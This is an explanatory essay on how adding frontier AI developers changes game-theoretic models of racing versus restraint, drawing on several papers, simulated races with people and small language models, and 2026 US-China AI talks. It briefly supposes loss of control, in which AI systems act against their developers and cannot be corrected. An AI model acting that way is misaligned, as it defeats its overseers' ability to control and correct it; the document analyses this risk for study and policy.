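# How additional frontier developers change a two-player AI safety game

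## What is the two-player game, and who are the additional players?

A frontier developer is a firm or state project able to build AI systems at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Much of the writing on how such developers compete reduces them to two players, either the United States and China or a pair of rival firms. Each player can choose restraint, which means slowing, pausing or limiting capability development for the sake of safety, or it can race, which means developing as fast as possible whatever the state of safety work. This differs from ordinary rivalry because both players face the danger of loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Loss of control would harm a player that held back as well as one that raced.

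The two-player game is popular, even though everybody in the field knows there are more than two developers, because it is simple enough to solve. Its solution is mildly encouraging, since two rivals that fear the same disaster can restrain each other without an outside enforcer. Understanding where this result comes from helps in working out what happens to it when other developers join.

### The game in numbers

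The first case assumes no danger. The numbers below are invented. Player A's number comes first in each pair, and higher is better.

| No shared risk | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 2, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B restrains, A gets 10 by racing and 6 by restraining. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by restraining. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 4 when they could have had 6 by both restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and joint racing is its only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

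Now suppose that as soon as anybody races, loss of control follows with probability p, and that it leaves both players with 0. Joint restraint is still worth 6. Every other cell shrinks by the factor 1 − p. With p at 0.5 the table becomes:

| Shared risk of 0.5 | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by restraining if its rival restrains (6 against 5), but still does better by racing if its rival races (2 against 1). The game therefore has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and both players prefer joint restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. The change happens when p exceeds 0.4, because 10 × (1 − p) then drops below 6. The threshold is lower if the players consider loss of control worse than ending up with nothing. For example, it falls to 0.2 if they value loss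 of control at −10.

Racing by both developers is still an equilibrium despite the danger. If B races, restraint by A does not change p and leaves A with the smaller share of whatever survives. In this table, that holds for any p below 1. A's best choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. At a risk of 0.5, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, while at 0.7 a one-in-six chance that B will restrain is enough.

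The two players can also disagree about p, because it is a belief. A government that puts the risk at 0.1 is still in the prisoner's dilemma and will race, since racing alone is worth 9 to it and joint restraint only 6. A rival that puts the risk at 0.5 then has to race as well, even though it would gladly have held back.

### Why a race between two states may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing to build artificial superintelligence must also accept that the risk shared by the two states is high. Artificial superintelligence is a system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing needs two assumptions: that the first state to build such a system gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their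 own survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and then ask what a race would look like.

Racing to build a superintelligence would invite war. To give a state a decisive advantage, the superintelligence must be able to cancel a nuclear power's threat of retaliation. A rival that sees such a project nearing completion therefore has reason to attack the data centres and chip plants first, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, in the hope that the war stays limited. The racing state avoids this only if its rival fails to grasp the stakes (which contradicts the assumption that states are well informed), if the project stays secret (unlikely at the necessary scale), or if the rival thinks it can still win, in which case the racing state's victory is in doubt.

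Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They point out that a system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would endanger the state that built it if it got out of control. A decisive advantage also requires a very fast jump in capabilities, because slow gains would let other states keep up, and the theoretical risk of losing control is highest during such a jump. Even a superintelligence that stays under control would give the people directing it a degree of domestic power that democratic checks could probably not contain. States should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and race only if they believe that others will. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and it has the structure of the second table above.

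The argument is strong against the people it is aimed at but weaker against everyone else, because much of it depends on AI giving one side a decisive advantage. If AI improves military power gradually, rivals can keep rough parity and nobody has an obvious reason to bomb a data centre. The dispute is then about how likely loss of control is in an ordinary commercial and military competition. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, which they regard as the dominant aim in US politics at the time of writing.

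Their account also includes a third party, Russia, which they name alongside China as a nuclear-armed adversary with reason to fear an American project. A state can influence how the race ends without having a frontier developer of its own.

### Racing and pacing over time

The tables assume each side decides once, but real developers monitor each other and adjust over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), economists at MIT and Columbia, model that situation in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They published the paper the same month that the chief executive of the AI firm Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and they ask when profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention.

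In the model, each of two firms chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A firm's capability is the sum of all its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, slower than a racing firm. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time, with a hazard (a probability per unit of time) that may grow with how far above it the firm is. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at rate β, with α greater than β.

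Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level at the threshold rise with it at speed g. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and a firm that is ahead decides whether and when to pause so that the other can do so.

In the simplest case, the hazard is constant above the threshold. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and both firms are on the threshold. If both switch from pacing to racing, each firm's speed rises by 0.5. A firm's own extra development adds 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to the growth rate of its profit, and its rival's extra development subtracts 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The net gain is 0.5, so both firms are better off racing if the hazard is below 0.5. In general, this lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β).

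A leader that slows down alone gives up the full 1.0, because its rival keeps racing and the leader recovers nothing through β. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only when the hazard it avoids is greater than 1.0. This upper cutoff is (1 − g)α.

| Hazard above the threshold | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

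At a hazard of 0.9, the firms are in the middle region. With the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, permanent pacing is worth 0.400 per unit of current profit and permanent racing 0.345, so both firms would rather pace. But if each expects the other to race, both race, as in the table with two equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same parameters, except that the hazard rises with distance and is equivalent overall to a constant 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slows down, lets its racing rival draw level, and then resumes racing, it earns 0.3396. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the start, and this small difference is enough to make it race.

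When the hazard exceeds 1.0, the racing equilibrium disappears, which never happened in the two-by-two game. This is because the risk here depends on the leader, so a firm that is ahead can make the world safe by slowing down, until its rival overtakes it. In the two-by-two game, one racer was enough to produce the whole risk, so a firm holding back alone did not reduce it. The effect of adding developers depends largely on which assumption is closer to the truth.

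These hazards are very high. One unit of time in the model is how long it would take two racing firms' profits to multiply by about 2.7. A hazard of 0.9 means a 59 per cent chance of disaster within that time, and even the lower cutoff of 0.5 means 39 per cent. The figures have to be that high because the firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which also counted the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. Faster safety work helps too, and raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2. The order of the regions and the existence of a middle one carry over to the real world, but the numbers are not estimates of it.

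A pact to pace the frontier is much easier to keep than to start late. Suppose the two firms are level but have already passed the threshold. To get back to safety, both must pause, and during the pause they go without growth while the hazard continues. At a hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas make this worthwhile only if the threshold can catch up within about 0.12 units of time. If it takes longer, both firms do better by continuing to race, even though both would have preferred to stay at the threshold.

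### What a rival cannot see

In the game so far, each firm sees the other's progress as it happens. In practice, AI firms use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible and starts to earn profits and create risk.

Delayed detection lets a firm profit from cheating. Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, and each threatens to race forever if it sees the other speed up. A firm that secretly speeds up pulls ahead until its rival notices. The rival then starts racing too, but with both at full speed, it can't catch up. The cheating firm keeps its lead, and the higher profits that come with it, until a disaster occurs.

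With the numbers used above, and the hazard again at 0.9, honest pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.377 if the rival takes a quarter of a unit of time to notice, and 0.410 if it takes a full unit. Cheating and pacing are worth the same at a delay of about 0.61, so pacing is an equilibrium only for delays up to that length.

But visibility matters only in the middle region. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing fails if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no matter how open the firms are, and holds if it is above the upper cutoff, no matter how long the delay. Between the cutoffs, a firm can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators who work inside the firms, such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

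Fudenberg and Koh prove these results for exactly two players. They have firms in mind, and say in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The proofs rely heavily on there being only two players. A firm that sees the agreement broken knows who broke it, and can respond by racing against that one rival. A leader that pauses is waiting for a single follower, and once that follower catches up, no one else is behind them.

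### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have started to talk about the shared danger. They have not agreed to slow anything down.

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met at the White House and agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) UDN, a Taiwanese news site, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date.

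In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described the agenda. Besides the incident channel, he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That list does not include binding duties for developers. Three days before the planned round, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

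Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The most concrete result emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

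In the same interview, Bessent said that the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he added that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days before he spoke, the US Commerce Department had tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A government would act this way if it thought the first table described the game, or if it thought the second did and expected the other side to race, and it's hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

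The dialogue also does little to address the problem of delay in the model of pacing. Governments use an incident channel to report something that has already gone wrong, so it doesn't show either side what the other is building. Common testing methods would help each government interpret the other's results, but only if the other shares them.

Another weakness of the talks is that they take place within the trade consultations, so a trade dispute that has little to do with AI can presumably stall them. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

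### Who else is playing

Suppose the dialogue did produce a pact. How many developers would it have to cover?

The US firms at or near the frontier are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also train models, but they matter more as suppliers of computing power to the others. China has DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, followed by large companies such as Tencent and Baidu. Several of the Chinese firms publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify. The European firm usually named is Mistral, a French company that has also published many open-weight models.

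State projects are harder to classify. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi, has built and published a family of models called Falcon, which are well short of the frontier. In the United States, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. Katzke and Futerman cite this proposal as a sign that the racing view is gaining influence. A government could also become a developer quickly by taking over an existing firm.

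If we count states, there can still be two players. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, reported that after the Shenzhen summit Trump told reporters the United States led and China was second, implying that no other country was close. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar view by arguing that only a state with AI labs, data centres and chip plants at its disposal could attempt superintelligence, which suggests the United States with its allies, and possibly China. Counting states assumes that each government can make its own firms comply.

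If the players are firms, there are at least ten of them, and the rivalries are different. OpenAI's closest competitors are a few miles away in California. Even without any Chinese companies, five American firms make ten pairs of rivals, each with its own version of the two-player game.

The number of players, counted by capability, depends on where one draws the line. If the line is at the very frontier, only a few firms qualify, sometimes one. That would be the right line in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the hazard depends on the leader alone and a firm behind the leader adds no danger of its own. But if any system above the safety threshold can cause the disaster, every developer past the threshold counts, including those far behind the leader. The count then depends on whether safety work advances faster than the followers do. If the followers are faster, the number of dangerous developers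 grows even when the leaders make no progress.

When the leader slows down, more players can also reach the frontier. In the model, a leader pacing at a speed of 0.5 with a racing follower 0.1 behind it loses its lead in 0.2 units of time. This is harmless and even useful if there are only two firms, because the follower has its own reasons to pace once it catches up. But with ten firms, the third, fourth and fifth also have time to catch up, and the bargain has to hold among all of them.

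## Do more developers make each one more reckless?

A pact among ten developers is harder to maintain if each feels more pressure to cut corners than it would if there were only two. Theorists disagree about whether that happens. In one well-known model, every additional developer makes all of them less careful. In another, developers are least careful when there are two of them, and each additional one makes the rest more careful. Both models are simple enough to work through by hand, so it is possible to trace the disagreement to their assumptions.

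### When only the winner's precautions count

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

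The size of μ determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 5, the gap in ability between the strongest and weakest possible teams is five times what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.1, a reckless team beats a careful one almost regardless of ability.

The other parameter is enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The team therefore doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

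Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, two things happen:

- It gets an extra chance of ε/μ to win a race that it would have lost. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the gain is ε × se/μ.
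- It becomes less safe in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 80 per cent for five and 90 per cent for ten.

Adding teams reduces the expected harm to each team from its own carelessness, because a team suffers that harm only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against more rivals. The expected gain from carelessness stays the same because two effects cancel out. The top two teams are more likely to be within ε of each other (probability nε/μ), but any particular team is less likely to be the runner-up (probability 1/n).

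### An exception when teams know only their own strength

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not that of the other teams. Strong teams expect to win anyway, so they take full precautions, while weak teams take fewer to improve their chances. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1.

If e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the denominator is 1.5 with two teams, so only teams in the bottom 30 per cent of the capability range cut corners. With five teams the denominator is 3, and the bottom 60 per cent cut them. A team with a capability of 2 becomes more reckless as competitors are added: it would take every precaution against one rival, but its safety level would drop to 0.67 against four.

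But the risk of disaster falls, from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. The most capable team always wins, so the winner is careless only if every team is weak. The chance of that is 0.3², or 9 per cent, with two teams and 0.6⁵, or 7.8 per cent, with five. When all the teams are weak, the best of five is usually stronger than the best of two and takes less risk, one in six on average instead of one in three.

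The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these disaster risks for two teams and for five:

| What teams know | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% → 80% | 0% → 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% → 83% | 3.0% → 1.3% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% → 83% | 9.7% → 21.9% |

The exception is narrow. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if μ is above about 3.8, so differences in ability have to be much larger than anything a team can gain by taking risks. The exception also disappears when every team's capability is public, because the leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, and that lead shrinks as more teams join. In the last row, the risk more than doubles.

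AI developers know a lot about each other because anyone can buy and test their products, but each also has unreleased models that its rivals can't see. That puts them somewhere between the last two rows, and counting on the exception would be unwise.

### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, by contrast, every developer ends up with a working system, and a single system with too few restrictions can cause a catastrophe for all of them. This is a weakest-link risk, meaning that it depends only on the least careful developer.

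Each of N players chooses a number x, which represents how loosely it restricts its technology. The catastrophe happens if any player's x reaches a critical level, but no one knows what that level is. If nobody reaches it, the players compete for a prize, and each player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of all players' x^α. The exponent α measures how much a higher x improves a player's chance of winning. If α is close to 0, all players have about the same chance, and if it is very large, the player with the highest x almost always wins.

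A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth π. So π measures how much a player wants to win compared with how much it fears the catastrophe. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to run any risk of ending human life. Polborn points out that this amounts to a π of 0.

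All players end up equally loose. A player that is stricter than the loosest one makes itself weaker without making anybody safer, so it relaxes its restrictions until it is just as loose. Only each player's reluctance to be looser than the others limits how loose they all become.

To see how the number of players affects that reluctance, suppose that α is 3, π is 0.1, and one player loosens its restrictions by 1 per cent. Its chance of winning rises by 0.75 percentage points with one rival, but by only 0.27 points with nine, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest. The player's loss in a catastrophe barely depends on the number of players. It loses 1 plus the share of the prize it could have expected, which comes to 1.05 with two players and 1.01 with ten.

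For a risk that rises in a straight line with x, Polborn derives the probability of catastrophe in the best equilibrium:

probability = 1 / [1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)]

With two players, the second term in the square brackets is 4 × 1.05/0.3 = 14, so the probability is 1/15.

| Developers | Extra chance of winning from loosening by 1% | Loss in a catastrophe | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
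| 2 | 0.75 points | 1.05 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.48 points | 1.02 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 0.27 points | 1.01 | 2.6% |

A developer on its own would have no one to beat and no reason to take any risk. In this model, the increase in each developer's risk-taking therefore comes entirely from adding a second developer, and adding a third starts to reduce it.

The decisiveness of the contest matters more than the number of developers. If α is 30 instead of 3, the probability of catastrophe is 42 per cent with two developers and 21 per cent with ten. Ten developers in a decisive contest are much more dangerous than two in an indecisive one. If α is high enough, all developers are as reckless as possible in the only equilibrium, no matter how little they value the prize.

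### How much of Polborn's result survives

These percentages describe the best equilibrium, but there are worse ones. As in the two-by-two game, everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium, because one developer holding back doesn't lower the risk. Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players in weakest-link games will naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and adds that the best equilibrium is the only one that remains if they move one after another.

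But developers don't take turns, and trusting every rival gets harder as the number of rivals grows. If a developer thinks each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent with one rival, 66 per cent with four and 39 per cent with nine. A developer that expects even one rival to be reckless has no reason to hold back. The formula leaves this out because it assumes the best equilibrium.

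The result also assumes that newcomers are no keener to win than the keenest developer already in the race. In Polborn's model, only the player with the highest π matters, since it is the first to be tempted beyond the common level, and the others follow. If a third developer with a π of 0.2 joins two developers with a π of 0.1, the probability of catastrophe rises from 6.7 to 11.1 per cent. A third developer with the same π as the other two would lower it to 6.1 per cent. After the keener developer joins, the risk does not fall back to its original level until there are seven developers in total.

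New developers differ in how much they want to win and how worried they are about catastrophe. The more there are, the more likely it is that at least one is unusually keen to win or unusually confident that catastrophe won't happen, a problem related to what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Each newcomer reduces what the others can gain from cutting corners, which Polborn's formula measures, but it may also set a new, lower standard for safety, which the formula leaves out.

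π must also be no greater than 1. A player with a π of 1 is indifferent between certain survival without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that coin toss. If π is above 1, three developers are worse than two, and if it is above 5, four are worse than three.

### Why the two models disagree

The two worked examples assume very different things about how much a developer minds losing. In the first, e is 1, so defeat is as bad as a disaster. In the second, π is 0.1, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.09 because π = e/(1 − e). (Polborn's limit of π = 1 is an enmity of 0.5.) This difference alone doesn't explain the disagreement. If e and μ are both 0.09, the formula from *Racing to the Precipice* still gives 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five, because only the ratio of e to μ matters.

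The models reach different results partly because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness creates risk. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness can hurt it only if it wins, and each team wins less often as more teams join. In Polborn's model, a player that goes beyond the common level raises the risk whether or not it wins.

The other is how newcomers change the competition for the lead. Armstrong and colleagues give ability a ceiling, so as more teams join, the best ones crowd together just below it. If ability instead has no ceiling and higher levels get steadily rarer (an exponential distribution), the leader's average lead over the runner-up is the same for any number of teams. With n teams, a team's gain and loss from cutting corners then both fall in proportion to 1/n, so the number of teams no longer affects how careful they are. In Polborn's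 contest, a small advantage is also worth less as more players join.

The next table applies the reasoning from *Racing to the Precipice* to all four combinations of these assumptions. Teams don't know anybody's capability, e is 0.09, and average ability is the same in both rows. Each cell gives the risk of disaster in the best equilibrium for two teams and for five. The first cell is the original model, and neither paper reports the figures in the other cells.

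| | Only the winner's carelessness counts | The least careful team sets the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ability has a ceiling | 50% → 80% | 4.5% → 7.3% |
| No ceiling, but high ability is rare | 50% → 50% | 4.5% → 0% |

Extra teams raise the risk in the top row but not in the bottom row. The two columns differ mostly in their starting risk, which is much lower on the right because a team there always suffers the consequences of its own carelessness.

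This advantage disappears when e is 1, which means that losing is as bad as a disaster. A careless team that ruins a rival's victory then loses nothing it values, and the formula for the top right cell becomes the same as for the top left. Polborn's model changes in the same way. With a very large π and an α of 3, the probability of catastrophe rises from 60 per cent with two developers to 71 per cent with five.

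What a developer expects to have left if it loses the race therefore matters a great deal. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing care only about their own profits, so a firm that expects to go bankrupt if it loses has little reason to fear a disaster. A government that expects a rival to dominate it permanently may feel much the same. By contrast, a company whose managers expect to live comfortably in third place has a lot to lose from a disaster, so Polborn's reasoning applies to it.

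The evidence seems to support Polborn on whose carelessness counts. Several developers' systems are already in use at the same time, and a company's model doesn't become harmless when a competitor's model overtakes it. In their preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) describe as extreme the assumption that only the winner creates risk. They also object to the assumption that even a tiny lead guarantees victory, and find that races are usually safer when small leads matter less.

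But adding more sources of risk doesn't necessarily make developers more careful. In the two-player model by Emery and colleagues, total risk depends on a weighted sum of both players' precautions. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions carry more weight, partly because losers tend to be weaker players who cut more corners, and partly because each player relies on the other's efforts. Polborn's players can't rely on each other in this way, because under a weakest-link rule one player's caution can't make up for another's carelessness.

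Money can have an effect of its own. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed, also in 2026, that fragmentation shifts an industry's resources towards speed if the pool of resources is fixed.

### When teams copy whoever is doing well

Players in the models so far work out their best strategy in advance. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead simulates races among a population of 100 players who imitate whoever is more successful. Some players always take precautions, some never do, and some start out safe and stay safe only while everyone else is safe. Unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability p a player that is always unsafe suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned.

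In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. A safe team then gets something only if all N teams are safe, and its share is 1/N. An unsafe team beats all the safe ones and splits the prize with any other unsafe teams, so it gets the whole prize if it is the only one, half if there are two, and so on. The sum of these shares for one to N unsafe teams is H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The unsafe team's speed multiplies this sum by s, and the risk of a setback multiplies it by 1 − p. Safe behaviour spreads only if 1/N > (1 − p) × s × H, or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s).

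With s = 1.5, teams would earn more if they were all safe whenever the setback risk is above 33 per cent, no matter how many teams there are. But safety spreads by imitation only when the risk is above 78 per cent with two teams, or 94 per cent with five. Between 33 per cent and that higher threshold, imitation leads the teams to behave in a way that makes them all worse off. Han and colleagues explain that the threshold rises because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

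In this model, a setback hurts only the team that took the risk. Han and colleagues checked what happens if it also wipes out the earnings of the safe teams in the same race, and the thresholds for short races stayed the same. A safe team racing against an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left for a setback to destroy. Losing the race and suffering a setback therefore leave it with nearly the same payoff, as they do when e is 1.

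In a very long race, developers live on the income they earn in each round. If nobody monitors them, conditionally safe teams (those that stay safe while everyone else does) hold out against unsafe ones when the setback risk is higher than the cost of safety divided by the income available in each round. This threshold is the same for any number of teams. For example, if safety costs 1 and the income is 6, it is 17 per cent for both two teams and five. The effect of adding developers therefore depends on whether they are competing for a single large prize that somebody will win soon.

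### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of this race on people. They recruited participants online, paired them, told them that each was a company developing a technology, and analysed the decisions of 338 participants. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

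A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a one in five chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end received 100 points, but could also lose everything. The probability of losing everything was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

These rules reward even a little recklessness because, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, the smallest lead is enough to win. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and runs only a ninth of the maximum risk. Even in the group where the maximum risk is 90 per cent, this player earns about 99 points on average.

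Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people who were generally willing to take risks would choose it more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the following results are exploratory.

The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks.

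The effect of position, which gave the paper its title, is the weaker of the two. It is barely significant in the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant without controlling for what the player did in the first round (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction.

If people do take more risks when they are behind, the number of developers matters in a way that Polborn's model can't capture, because everyone in that model is level. In a group of ten, up to nine developers can be behind, compared with only one in a pair. The experiment involved only pairs, so it doesn't show that larger groups behave this way. It also left out the shared danger, because a player's Unsafe choices never put the rival at risk of losing everything. Unlike real developers, the online participants were playing for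 points, had no investors, regulators or safety staff, and hadn't spent years working on the system they were racing to finish.

### Language models in races of three to five

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) did vary the number of players, but their players were language models. They extended the rules of the human experiment to larger groups. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, played against copies of themselves in 180 races, making 6,120 decisions in total. The table shows how often they chose Unsafe.

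| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

For both models, the rate rises from three players to four and falls from four to five. Pham and colleagues don't claim that group size caused these differences. Each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races, and there was no matching set of two-player races for comparison.

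The payoffs also changed with group size. All players share a fixed income in each round, and choosing Safe costs a player 1 point. If everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 0.33 points per round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five. Any change in behaviour could therefore be a response to the payoffs instead of the number of rivals. The instructions were also longer for larger groups.

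The results only partly support the idea that players who are behind take more risks. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 per cent of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 per cent when it was last. But when the prompt described the company's executive as highly willing to take risks, leaders chose Unsafe more often than players in last place, at 63 per cent against 50 per cent. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because choosing Unsafe puts a player in the lead, so the leaders are mostly players who were reckless from the start. Position made hardly any difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

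It is also unclear how well such models understand the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when working out how a round had changed the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs.

The wording of the prompt affected how often models chose Unsafe far more than the number of players did. In a separate set of races, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of Unsafe choices by 98 percentage points. The largest difference between group sizes for the same model was about three points.

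## Does each developer carry less responsibility when there are more?

Extra rivals can change how responsible a developer feels, as well as what it stands to win. People who say that responsibility is diluted in a larger group may mean that one developer's restraint does less to reduce the total risk, that each developer assumes somebody else will do the necessary work, that each bears a smaller share of the blame after an accident, or that nobody can tell whose system caused it. These effects have different causes, and some barely depend on how many developers there are.

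### How much one developer's restraint achieves

Suppose every developer that races has a 20 per cent chance of causing a loss of control, independently of the others. A developer without rivals removes all 20 percentage points of risk by stopping. With one rival, stopping helps only if the rival doesn't cause a loss of control anyway, so it removes 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 points. The table shows the results for more rivals, and for developers that each pose a risk of only 2 per cent.

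| Developers | Risk removed if one stops (20% each) | Risk removed if one stops (2% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 16.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 8.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 1.7 points |

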